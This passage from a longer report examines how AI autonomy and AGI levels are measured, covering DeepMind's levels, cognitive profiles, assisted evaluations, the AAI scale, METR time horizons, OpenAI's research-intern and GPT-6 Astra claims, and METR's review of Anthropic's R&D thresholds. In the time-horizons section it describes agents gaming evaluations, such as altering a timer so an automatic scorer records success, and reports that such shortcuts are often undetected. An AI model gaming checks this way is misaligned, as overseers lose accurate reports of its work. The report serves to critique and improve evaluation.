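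### Mistakes that follow

People who confuse permission with ability may trust a system too much. A shop owner who learns that a competitor's agent issues refunds without approval might assume that the agent is reliable, when the competitor may just have switched off the approval step. People may also assume that an agent that needs approval for everything is too weak to do much harm, when it may be able to do a great deal of harm once someone removes that requirement.

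Confusing autonomy with capability can also make a product decision look like a technical advance. Claude Code's default level on Feng and colleagues' scale would have jumped in August 2026, when auto mode became the default on several plans, even if Anthropic had released no new model.

Treating a benchmark score as permission to act can do more harm. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of a benchmark's tasks, and a company then lets it change 200 customer records a day without approval. At the same success rate, it will get about ten records wrong every day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly someone notices the errors and whether the changes can be undone, and the score measures neither.

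The success rate may also change in real applications. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that benchmarks predict performance there poorly. Test answers can leak into the training data, developers can tune a model to a particular test, and real-world data may differ from the benchmark data.

The word "autonomous" in the name of a test can make this mistake more likely. METR measures time horizons, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete autonomously at a given success rate. Presgraves calls this "directed autonomy" because it measures how much a system can do once someone has told it to work alone. A model with an eight-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would fail about half of eight-hour tasks, so a manager who left it alone with one should plan to check the result.

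## Testing whether a system is at a given level

An organization sets an agent's permission level through its rules, so no test is needed to establish it. A performance level is harder to establish, because it means that a system does as well as a certain share of people across a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues described the kind of test that Google DeepMind's levels would need, but left three questions open: which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They thought people from many organizations and disciplines should help answer these questions.

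### How many tasks are "most"

Morris and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of a benchmark a system must pass at a given level to be rated at that level. They write that a majority is enough for practical purposes. They also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They mention a 90% rule as an example but do not adopt it.

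A hypothetical system is tested on a benchmark of 20 tasks. It performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 15 of them, and reaches the 90th percentile on nine of those 15. On the remaining five tasks, it does about as well as an unskilled person.

| Share of tasks required | Tasks needed | The system's level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 11 | Competent AGI, two tasks short of Expert |
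| 75% | 15 | Competent AGI |
| 90% | 18 | Emerging AGI |

The system and its results are the same in every row, but it would count as an AGI in only the first two under the many definitions that match the Competent level.

The result also depends on how testers divide the work into tasks. Suppose one of the five failures is handling a customer's complaint. Testers could split that into reading the complaint, checking the order, drafting a reply and deciding whether to involve a manager. If they split all five failures into four tasks each, and the system failed every one, it would pass 15 of 35 tasks (43%) and be only Emerging even under the majority rule. If they instead split each of the 15 successes into four, it would pass 60 of 65 (92%) and be Competent even under the 90% rule.

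It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has. Testers need only find enough tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. Under the 90% rule, three failures out of 20 would be enough.

Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence of a system's level than failing it, because no list of tasks can include everything a general system might have to do. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark", with a procedure for inventing and agreeing on new tasks. They expect a system will eventually fail only tasks so unusual that the failures no longer matter in practice. Until then, a system could lose its level when testers add tasks, even if the system has not changed.

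### Comparing ten faculties with people

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to fill part of this gap. They used research on the human mind to list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. The last two in the table combine several of the others.

| Faculty | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Recognizing objects, following speech, understanding text and code |
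| Generation | Writing, speaking, operating a computer |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by practice or by watching someone |
| Memory | Recalling facts and events, remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back a response, switching between ways of thinking |
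| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Their protocol has three stages:

1. The system attempts many tasks, each aimed at a specific ability. The questions stay private so that the system cannot have seen them in training, and the tasks vary in format and difficulty. An independent party audits the tasks and the results, which is more than Anthropic's self-rated R&D index has so far.
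2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample represents the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma in the United States.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its "cognitive profile".

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that.

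This is much stricter about weaknesses than a rule based on "most" tasks. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on everything except metacognition, where it is at the 40th. On a 20-task benchmark with two tasks for each faculty, it would pass 18. If the comparison groups were the same, even the 90% rule would put it at level 4 of DeepMind's scale (Virtuoso, since renamed Exceptional), but its cognitive profile would be of the first, weakest kind.

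DeepMind's levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the newer cognitive framework compares it with educated adults in general. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 can read computer code. A system that understands code better than the 900 who can't read it and 20 of those who can outperforms 92% of the sample. Among people with the skill, it is only at the 20th percentile, well short of Competent. A percentile from the cognitive framework therefore doesn't directly give a level in DeepMind's older matrix.

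Estimating high percentiles also requires a large sample of people. In a sample of 100, the difference between the 98th and 99th percentiles is one person, whose score may not reflect their usual performance. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty around every score. Besides the limits of the sample, they attribute uncertainty to badly written tasks, tasks that do not isolate the faculty they are meant to test, and AI systems that give very different answers to the same question.

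They report no results for real systems and say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academic researchers to build private tests.

Tools make some faculties hard to test. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures what the system remembers. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the quiz then compares how well people and the system search. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. The same model can then get different scores with different software around it. This issue also underlies the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

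A profile would not show how a system behaves when it has a choice, such as how willing it is to take risks. It also would not replace a trial on the job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, also tries to define AGI through psychology. According to *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, the definition uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. These include knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term storage, retrieval, visual and auditory processing, and speed. The standard for each is a well-educated adult. The score is meant to keep strength in one ability from hiding a severe weakness in another.

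A single score can hide a system's weaknesses or its strengths, depending on how it is calculated. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term storage would average 90%, even though it could not remember the next day what a colleague had taught it. Scoring it by its weakest ability would give zero and hide everything it does well. Reporting the ten results separately avoids both problems. Burnell and colleagues cite this paper among earlier efforts that, in their view, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems with people robustly enough.

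### Testing an agent with a user on standby

These tests don't measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, because they don't record what the user does. Feng and colleagues' "assisted evaluation" keeps a user on standby, either a person or another AI agent, and increases that user's involvement until the agent being tested reaches a target success rate, such as 80% of tasks.

| Round | What the user does | Success rate |
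|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 55% |
| 2 | Approves or refuses actions | 70% |
| 3 | Also gives advice and preferences | 84% |

The agent first passes the target in the third round. The testers compare the user's log of each intervention with the scale's description of each role. The user acted as a consultant in this round, so the agent is at level 3. If the agent had kept failing, the user would have shared the work as a collaborator in a fourth round and taken charge of it as an operator in a fifth.

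Five rounds can be expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting from a guess. Testers who started at level 3 would see the agent score 84%, then see it score 70% with less help, and stop after two rounds.

The level depends heavily on the target success rate. The same agent would be at level 5 with a target of 50%, level 4 with a target of 70%, and level 2 or lower with a target of 90%. Feng and colleagues leave the target to the tester, so a level means little unless the tester also reports the target. The right target presumably varies with the work, since an agent that suggests restaurants can be allowed to fail more often than one that pays invoices.

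Chance also affects an agent's score. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues mention, has 175 tasks modelled on work at a software company. An agent that completed 147 of them would score 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. Even with that many tasks, the testers could not be confident that the agent's true success rate was above 80%.

Agents with the same average score can also differ in how predictable they are. One agent might always succeed on the same 80 tasks out of 100, while another succeeds on every task four times in five. Lassiter and Bent include a measure that distinguishes the two by running each task under several slightly different conditions and counting only the worst result. Over three runs, the first agent would still score 80%, while the second would score about 51% if its failures were independent. A user could safely leave the first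 agent alone with the 80 tasks it can do, but wouldn't know when to check the second.

The person on standby also affects the result. An experienced accountant might help an agent complete a tax return with two remarks, while a student might need to do half the work. A level from an assisted evaluation therefore describes an agent working with a particular kind of user. A tester who replaces the person with another AI agent assumes that it will help as a person would.

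### Help needed and help designed in

The biggest problem with this test is that it measures how much help an agent needs, while the scale is based on how much human involvement the agent was designed for. A better model can therefore raise the test result even if the agent's design hasn't changed.

A hypothetical agent is excellent at bookkeeping, but its code makes it wait for approval before every payment. In the first round, nobody is there to approve payments, so it fails every task that involves one. It passes the second round. The test therefore puts it at level 4, which matches its design but is little indication of its skill.

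The second agent has no way to contact its user, so by design it is at level 5. It succeeds on 55% of tasks on its own. The testers cannot run a second round, because the user cannot approve the agent's actions or advise it. They could add a way for the agent to ask questions, but they would then be testing a different agent. The procedure therefore gives this agent no level, even though its level is obvious from its design.

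Feng and colleagues also describe what they want to measure in two ways, as the involvement an agent *requests* and as the minimum it *needs*. An agent can request much more involvement than it needs. A cautious agent, for example, might ask 30 questions during a job that it would have finished just as well without an answer.

A tester could avoid choosing between these meanings by reporting two levels, one for the agent's design and one for the help it needs to reach a stated success rate. If an agent is designed for a user who acts as an observer, but needs the user to act as a consultant to reach 80%, it is working with too little supervision. If it needs less help than its design calls for, the developer may be asking for more of the user's time than necessary, or may have a good reason to, such as wanting someone to be accountable.

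### Reading the design from the code

An agent's code is often better evidence than its performance of the level it was designed for. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposes scoring agents by inspecting their code. Feng and colleagues point out that this costs less than running tests and avoids the risk of letting an unknown agent act.

Here is what an inspector might find in a simplified purchasing agent:

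```
tools = [search, edit_order, pay, ask_user]
while not finished:
    action = model("Choose the next action", history, tools)
    if action.tool == pay:
        wait_for_approval(action)
    history.append(run(action))
```

The inspector learns that the agent chooses its own next step and can edit an order without asking, but cannot pay without approval. The need for approval rules out level 5, where an agent never stops to ask.

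The code alone is not enough to determine whether the agent is at level 3 or level 4, because the model may use the `ask_user` tool ten times an hour or never. It may ask which supplier the user prefers, treating the user as a consultant (level 3), or ask only for a missing password, treating the user as an approver (level 4). Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a reasonable first step but insufficient alone, because it doesn't show how the agent and user interact.

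A related problem arises if the developer deletes the approval line and instead prompts the model, "Always ask before you pay." An inspector would find a request for approval in both versions, but only the original version enforces it. To learn how often the model follows the instruction, the inspector would have to run the agent or read records of its past work. Those records would cover ordinary use and might not include the rare purchase for which approval matters most.

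### Gates with numbers

The Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale replaces such judgements with numerical thresholds. Przemyslaw Chojecki proposed it in November 2025 in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. It scores an agent from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes, and an agent must pass every required gate to reach a level. AAI-3 is "Baby AGI" and AAI-4 is "Full AGI".

| Axis | What it measures | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
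|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions taken without interruption | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Generality | Share of task families passed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | Depth of the plans it completes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | Retention and retrieval over days | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy | Use of the required tools as they change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes the agent makes to itself | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
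| Coordination | Gains from using several agents | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| World model | Accuracy of its stated probabilities | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | Good work per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Embodiment | Reliable and safe physical action | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The upper levels also require an agent to keep up with change. To reach AAI-2, it must keep at least 80% of its original overall score for seven days while websites and software libraries change, without human repairs. To reach AAI-3, it must find and install a new tool that improves its results. The testers then remove the tool, and the improvement must disappear, because the agent might have improved for some other reason.

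Chojecki tests self-revision by comparing the revised agent with an unchanged copy. In his example, an agent builds a new search index and its retrieval score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The unchanged copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, perhaps because the test became easier, so the agent gets credit for only the remaining 0.04.

The thresholds have much less support. Chojecki calls them defaults that people in each field may tighten. He tested no real agents, so he has no data showing that an agent scoring 0.7 for planning can do something that one scoring 0.65 cannot. AAI-3 also requires a minimum rate of self-improvement, but he gives no number for it, and evaluators are supposed to publish one before they start. A threshold would be easier to defend if, for example, agents above it finished real projects far more often than those just below it.

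Even a well-chosen threshold would depend on how evaluators convert raw results into scores. They pick a lower anchor *L*, which scores 0, and an upper anchor *U*, which scores 1. A raw result *r* between them becomes:

score = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

Suppose an agent's raw result for planning is 0.62 and the lower anchor is 0.4. If the upper anchor is 0.8, the agent scores 0.55, enough for AAI-2 but not AAI-3. If the upper anchor is 0.7, it scores 0.73 and passes the AAI-3 gate. For the upper anchor, the paper recommends an expert team or the maximum possible result in one section and a typical well-educated adult in another. Evaluators who followed different sections could therefore give the same agent different levels.

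The autonomy axis is also flawed, because it can score a failed run above a successful one. The score is the number of actions an agent takes in a row without interruption, up to a cap, divided by the cap. With a cap of 20, an agent that finishes a job alone in five actions scores 0.25, before any conversion, while one that takes 20 uninterrupted actions and fails scores 1. Chojecki also recommends reporting the share of tasks completed without human help, which would be a better basis for the gate.

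Some agents fit no level. AAI-1 requires a self-revision score of exactly zero, while AAI-2 requires self-improvement on at least seven consecutive days. An agent that improved itself for three days and then stopped would meet neither requirement.

The paper's demonstration also departs from its own formula. The overall index is a geometric mean, so a zero on any axis should make the index zero. Two of the four types of system in the demonstration score zero for self-revision, yet their indexes are 0.13 and 0.40. Chojecki states clearly that the numbers are synthetic and are not claims about actual products.

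*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), which appeared the following month, leaves the thresholds even more open, representing them with symbols that have no assigned values. An agent's score in each family of tasks is its lowest score on any test in that family. The paper also changes the lowest level, AAI-0, from fixed automation that runs scripted work with almost no interruption to systems that need human oversight at every step. A backup script that runs unattended overnight would fit the November definition but not the December one.

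The November paper proposes one measure that doesn't use levels, a "delegability frontier", which is a curve showing the best quality an agent can achieve with each amount of human help. If people would give at most ten interventions per task, an autonomy demand of 0.7 allows three on average, and a demand of 1 allows none. A manager who could spare three interventions would read the expected quality off the curve and decide whether it was good enough. Like an assisted evaluation, this measures the help an agent needs, but it doesn't distinguish one word of approval from ten minutes of advice unless the tester also records how much time or effort each intervention takes.

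### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is also a continuous measure, but it concerns what a model can do alone. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks that take human experts different lengths of time, then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

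A model with an eight-hour horizon and a β of 1 would succeed on about 89% of one-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. With a β of 0.5, a model with the same horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. The usual headline figure leaves out this difference, which would matter to a manager who wants dependable work.

Because the horizon is a length of time, METR doesn't need to decide where one level ends and the next begins. Turning it into a level would require a threshold, such as a full working day, and a reason for choosing it. The horizon is also a poor measure of generality, because a model could have a horizon of many hours in programming and a much shorter one in work that requires negotiation.

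The main practical obstacle is that long tasks are expensive to write and to try out on human experts, so a test is likely to contain few of them. Suppose a test has five tasks of 16 hours each, a model succeeds on three, and β is 1. Its horizon, estimated from those tasks alone, would be 24 hours. With two successes, it would be less than 11 hours. Results on shorter tasks would make the estimate somewhat more stable, but if the model passes nearly all of them, those results give little indication of where it would start to fail. Any horizon longer than the longest task in the test is an extrapolation.

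Cheating could have the same effect. An agent told to make a program faster might alter the timer, and an automatic scorer would record a success. If one of the three successes on the 16-hour tasks involved cheating like this and the tester counted it as a failure, the horizon would drop from 24 hours to less than 11. The tester could instead leave the task out, or count it as a success because the agent met the scorer's criteria.

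Lassiter and Bent's account of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that agents often take such shortcuts and that evaluations seldom detect or penalize them. The project runs agents on nine benchmarks and automatically analyses their logs, partly to find successes the agents did not earn. Unearned successes can distort the results of any method that counts completed tasks. In an assisted evaluation, an agent that cheated in the first round would pass without help and be rated level 5, where nobody would check its work.

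## Company announcements that a level has been reached

In October 2024, Sam Altman said that o1 had clearly reached stage 2 of OpenAI's scale. OpenAI had published no test for that stage, so outsiders could not check his claim. The company has since released agents, including Operator and ChatGPT Agent, that take actions on a user's behalf. These agents fit the short description of stage 3 but may not fit the longer one.

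According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. Three days earlier, its president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the arrival of AGI. Unlike the intern claim, the AGI claim had no written definition or deadline.

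### From stages to dated goals

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, March 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. The goal for 2028 was a system of many agents, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined as "a whole research lab in a data center".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Heaven's article had called the intern "autonomous". Both descriptions could fit an agent that works alone on a task a person chose, but a system that needs frequent direction would meet only OpenAI's definition.

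OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting its progress in terms of the five stages. The September announcement does not mention them. An intern resembles a stage 3 Agent and an automated researcher resembles a stage 4 Innovator, but OpenAI draws neither comparison. Stage 3 left unclear whether a task's length in days meant the time the agent runs or the time a person would need. The new definition uses the time a person would need.

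OpenAI's vocabulary has changed too. The announcement discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Willison suggested this had become the company's "new AGI".

A dated goal commits a company to more than a list of stages does. OpenAI never said when it would reach stage 4, but it set a date for the intern, and reporters would have noticed if it had missed that date. The intern goal was still imprecise, because OpenAI did not state how often the intern had to succeed or how much help it could have.

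### The evidence for the research intern

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. For every workday of human labour, the research organization's agents ran for 3.1 workdays of eight hours each.

As eWeek points out, that ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It may not measure how much work gets done either. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment adds a full workday, while an agent that finishes a job in four hours adds half as much as one that takes eight hours to do the same job.

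OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but adds that its computing power had grown too. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements. The fall in attendance is a small piece of evidence, but it concerns people's behaviour rather than the volume of computing.

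The success rates are more directly relevant to the definition. An AI classifier processed researchers' sessions with agents, labeled each task as successful or not, and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

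Suppose agents attempt 100 such tasks and succeed at 80, with someone intervening in 45 of those 80. The success rate is 80%, but the agents finished only 35 tasks without intervention. Whether this disqualifies the agents depends on what the interventions were. The definition allows a researcher to direct an agent, for example by telling it which of two charts she prefers, but a researcher who finds the bug that has stopped the agent is doing part of the task. OpenAI's announcement does not distinguish between these two kinds of intervention.

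The definition also includes longer tasks than this figure covers. A three-day job for a skilled researcher is at least three times as long as an eight-hour one, and OpenAI writes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Results on tasks that take a few days would best support the claim, but the text of the announcement gives no success rate for them.

OpenAI's success rates could also be too high because they exclude sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 100 sessions produced 60 successes, 20 failures and 20 unclear results, the reported rate would be 75%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate and presumably keep for themselves some that they expect an agent to fail.

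OpenAI categorised the work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' output grew in every category from January to August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. OpenAI did not report Epoch AI's automation levels in the announcement, so readers cannot compare its results with Anthropic's 26%.

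### Grading the intern's definition

Aguilera Briones graded OpenAI's charter on five criteria from his framework, published in June 2026, for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle a public dispute. An evaluator grades a definition as low, partial or high on each criterion, then asks who controls the definition. He designed the framework for AGI, but most of its questions also apply to a narrower claim such as OpenAI's. The grades below apply his criteria to the intern.

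| Criterion | What it asks | The research intern |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent evaluators agree on whether a system passed? | Partial: the tasks have a rough length, but no required success rate or limit on help |
| Generality | Does the definition require breadth that the claimant cannot adjust afterwards? | Low: "well-defined research tasks" could be a narrow selection |
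| Explicitness on autonomy | Does it state whether the system must set its own goals? | High: people direct the work |
| Reference standard | Does it specify whom or what the system must match? | Partial: "a skilled researcher" could be a new graduate or a team leader |
| Procedural stability | Does the same rule keep the same meaning over time? | Partial: the date and the rough task length were public in advance, but not the method of measurement |
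| Governance audit | Who wrote the rule, gains from the result, certifies it and can change it? | OpenAI in every case, and the announcement names no outside verifier |

The low grade for generality is the least damaging, because people don't expect an intern to do everything. The grade for operationalizability matters more, because reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a given result meets the definition. For example, if agents completed half of all three-day tasks with two interventions per task, evaluators could disagree about whether to call them an intern.

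Aguilera Briones does not add the grades together, since a total would hide the differences that the framework is meant to show. He also keeps the audit separate from the grades, because a company with an interest in the result can write a good definition and still not be a neutral judge. He chose the definitions and did the grading himself, and he acknowledges that independent evaluators have not yet tested whether they would reach the same grades.

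Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) mainly criticizes the lack of a neutral judge, pointing out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial reason to show that it meets its targets.

The announcement can also be read more favourably. OpenAI named a month almost a year ahead and later published figures that weaken its own claim, including those on the frequent interventions and the small amount of planning. It warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as the individual measurements suggest. Without the announcement, outsiders would know much less about how its researchers work. OpenAI also argues that governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

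Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki also published an essay that weekend about the dangers of faster AI progress, calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Both readings are partly right. OpenAI committed to a date, but its standard was so loose that it is hard to say what result in September would have counted as failure. The company could fix this before March 2028 by publishing, in advance, a sample of the research tasks, the required success rate and the amount of help allowed, and by letting someone else run the test.

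### Brockman's AGI claim

Brockman told reporters at the Astra launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment.

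Android Authority noted that OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim.

Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Information Age reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman about the term but thought OpenAI still needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

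Whether Astra qualifies depends largely on the missing definition. To meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical work. Those scores alone cannot show how it would compare with employees across the economy.

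Before Astra came out, Aguilera Briones had examined a similar hypothetical claim, that current systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the evidence of 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on performance at chosen tasks supported the claim. A definition based on a full profile of human abilities did not support it because the systems had serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Nor did a definition based on how efficiently a system learns, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems that people find easy.

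That last piece of evidence is now out of date, because OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, though not necessarily under the competition's conditions. The strongest case for Brockman's view therefore rests on learning, particularly the newer ARC-AGI-3.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system can't get full marks by trying everything. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

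The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on its semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
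| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. Changing the harness affected Astra's performance more than changing the reasoning effort. Even at the lowest effort setting, Astra did far better with the adapter than at the highest setting without it.

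OpenAI had argued for the adapter's approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again after every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company said this setup was closer to how customers use its models.

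The comparison with people somewhat supports OpenAI's argument, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago and would probably play much worse if she forgot it after every move. But ARC Prize has good reasons for its Standard harness. The harness gives every company's model the same interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize also cannot see the hidden reasoning that the adapter carries forward.

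The 99.9% therefore shows what Astra can do with memory features designed for it, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models. OpenAI's launch table mixed the two kinds of score by putting Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares like with like, 62.7% against 7.8%, and still finds an enormous improvement.

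The same article reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The results aren't directly comparable, because a model can clear a level without doing so efficiently. Even so, finishing all the games is weak evidence that Astra in particular crossed a threshold if an older model from another company can do it with the right software.

ARC Prize was impressed that Astra, at the maximum setting with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which the foundation had not expected. But the foundation declined to call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals that represent little of the real world. The foundation had also warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect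 score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

A critic could still object that no score would then be enough. ARC Prize intends each new benchmark to test what current systems cannot do, so a model that saturates one version will face another. This helps find weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. Walsh doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not.

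Forlini compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five of its other results had changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate on one hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some changes favoured competitors. A researcher at another company said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a figure.

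The US government reviewed Astra before its release, but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) stresses that the review was voluntary and not a form of approval. The review is not evidence that the model is AGI.

Companies are more reserved about AGI when they write to investors. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* reports on a study of filings with the US securities regulator up to 14 October 2026, which found that only Meta, of 515 large companies, had used the language of AGI or superintelligence in an annual report. Huang's statement that AGI had arrived was a social media post.

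### A threshold that signals danger

A company has less reason to announce that its AI has become dangerous than that it has reached the level of an intern. Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

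Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. According to ETV Bharat, the Anthropic analysis that Sam McCandlish promised after METR's assessment is also meant to cover where the company stands under this policy.

METR's review was a stronger outside check than OpenAI's intern claim received, because METR had access to internal data. Anthropic could redact what METR published, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

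METR's work also shows why staff impressions are a poor basis for declaring a level. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR used the models' benchmark scores to estimate a speed-up of only 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures measure different things and cover different periods, but a company that relied on staff estimates could announce a much larger change than its models' results support.

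OpenAI's next deadline may get more outside scrutiny. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the company has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory. If these evaluators can see researchers' sessions with agents, they could check how often the automated researcher succeeds and how often a person has to step in.
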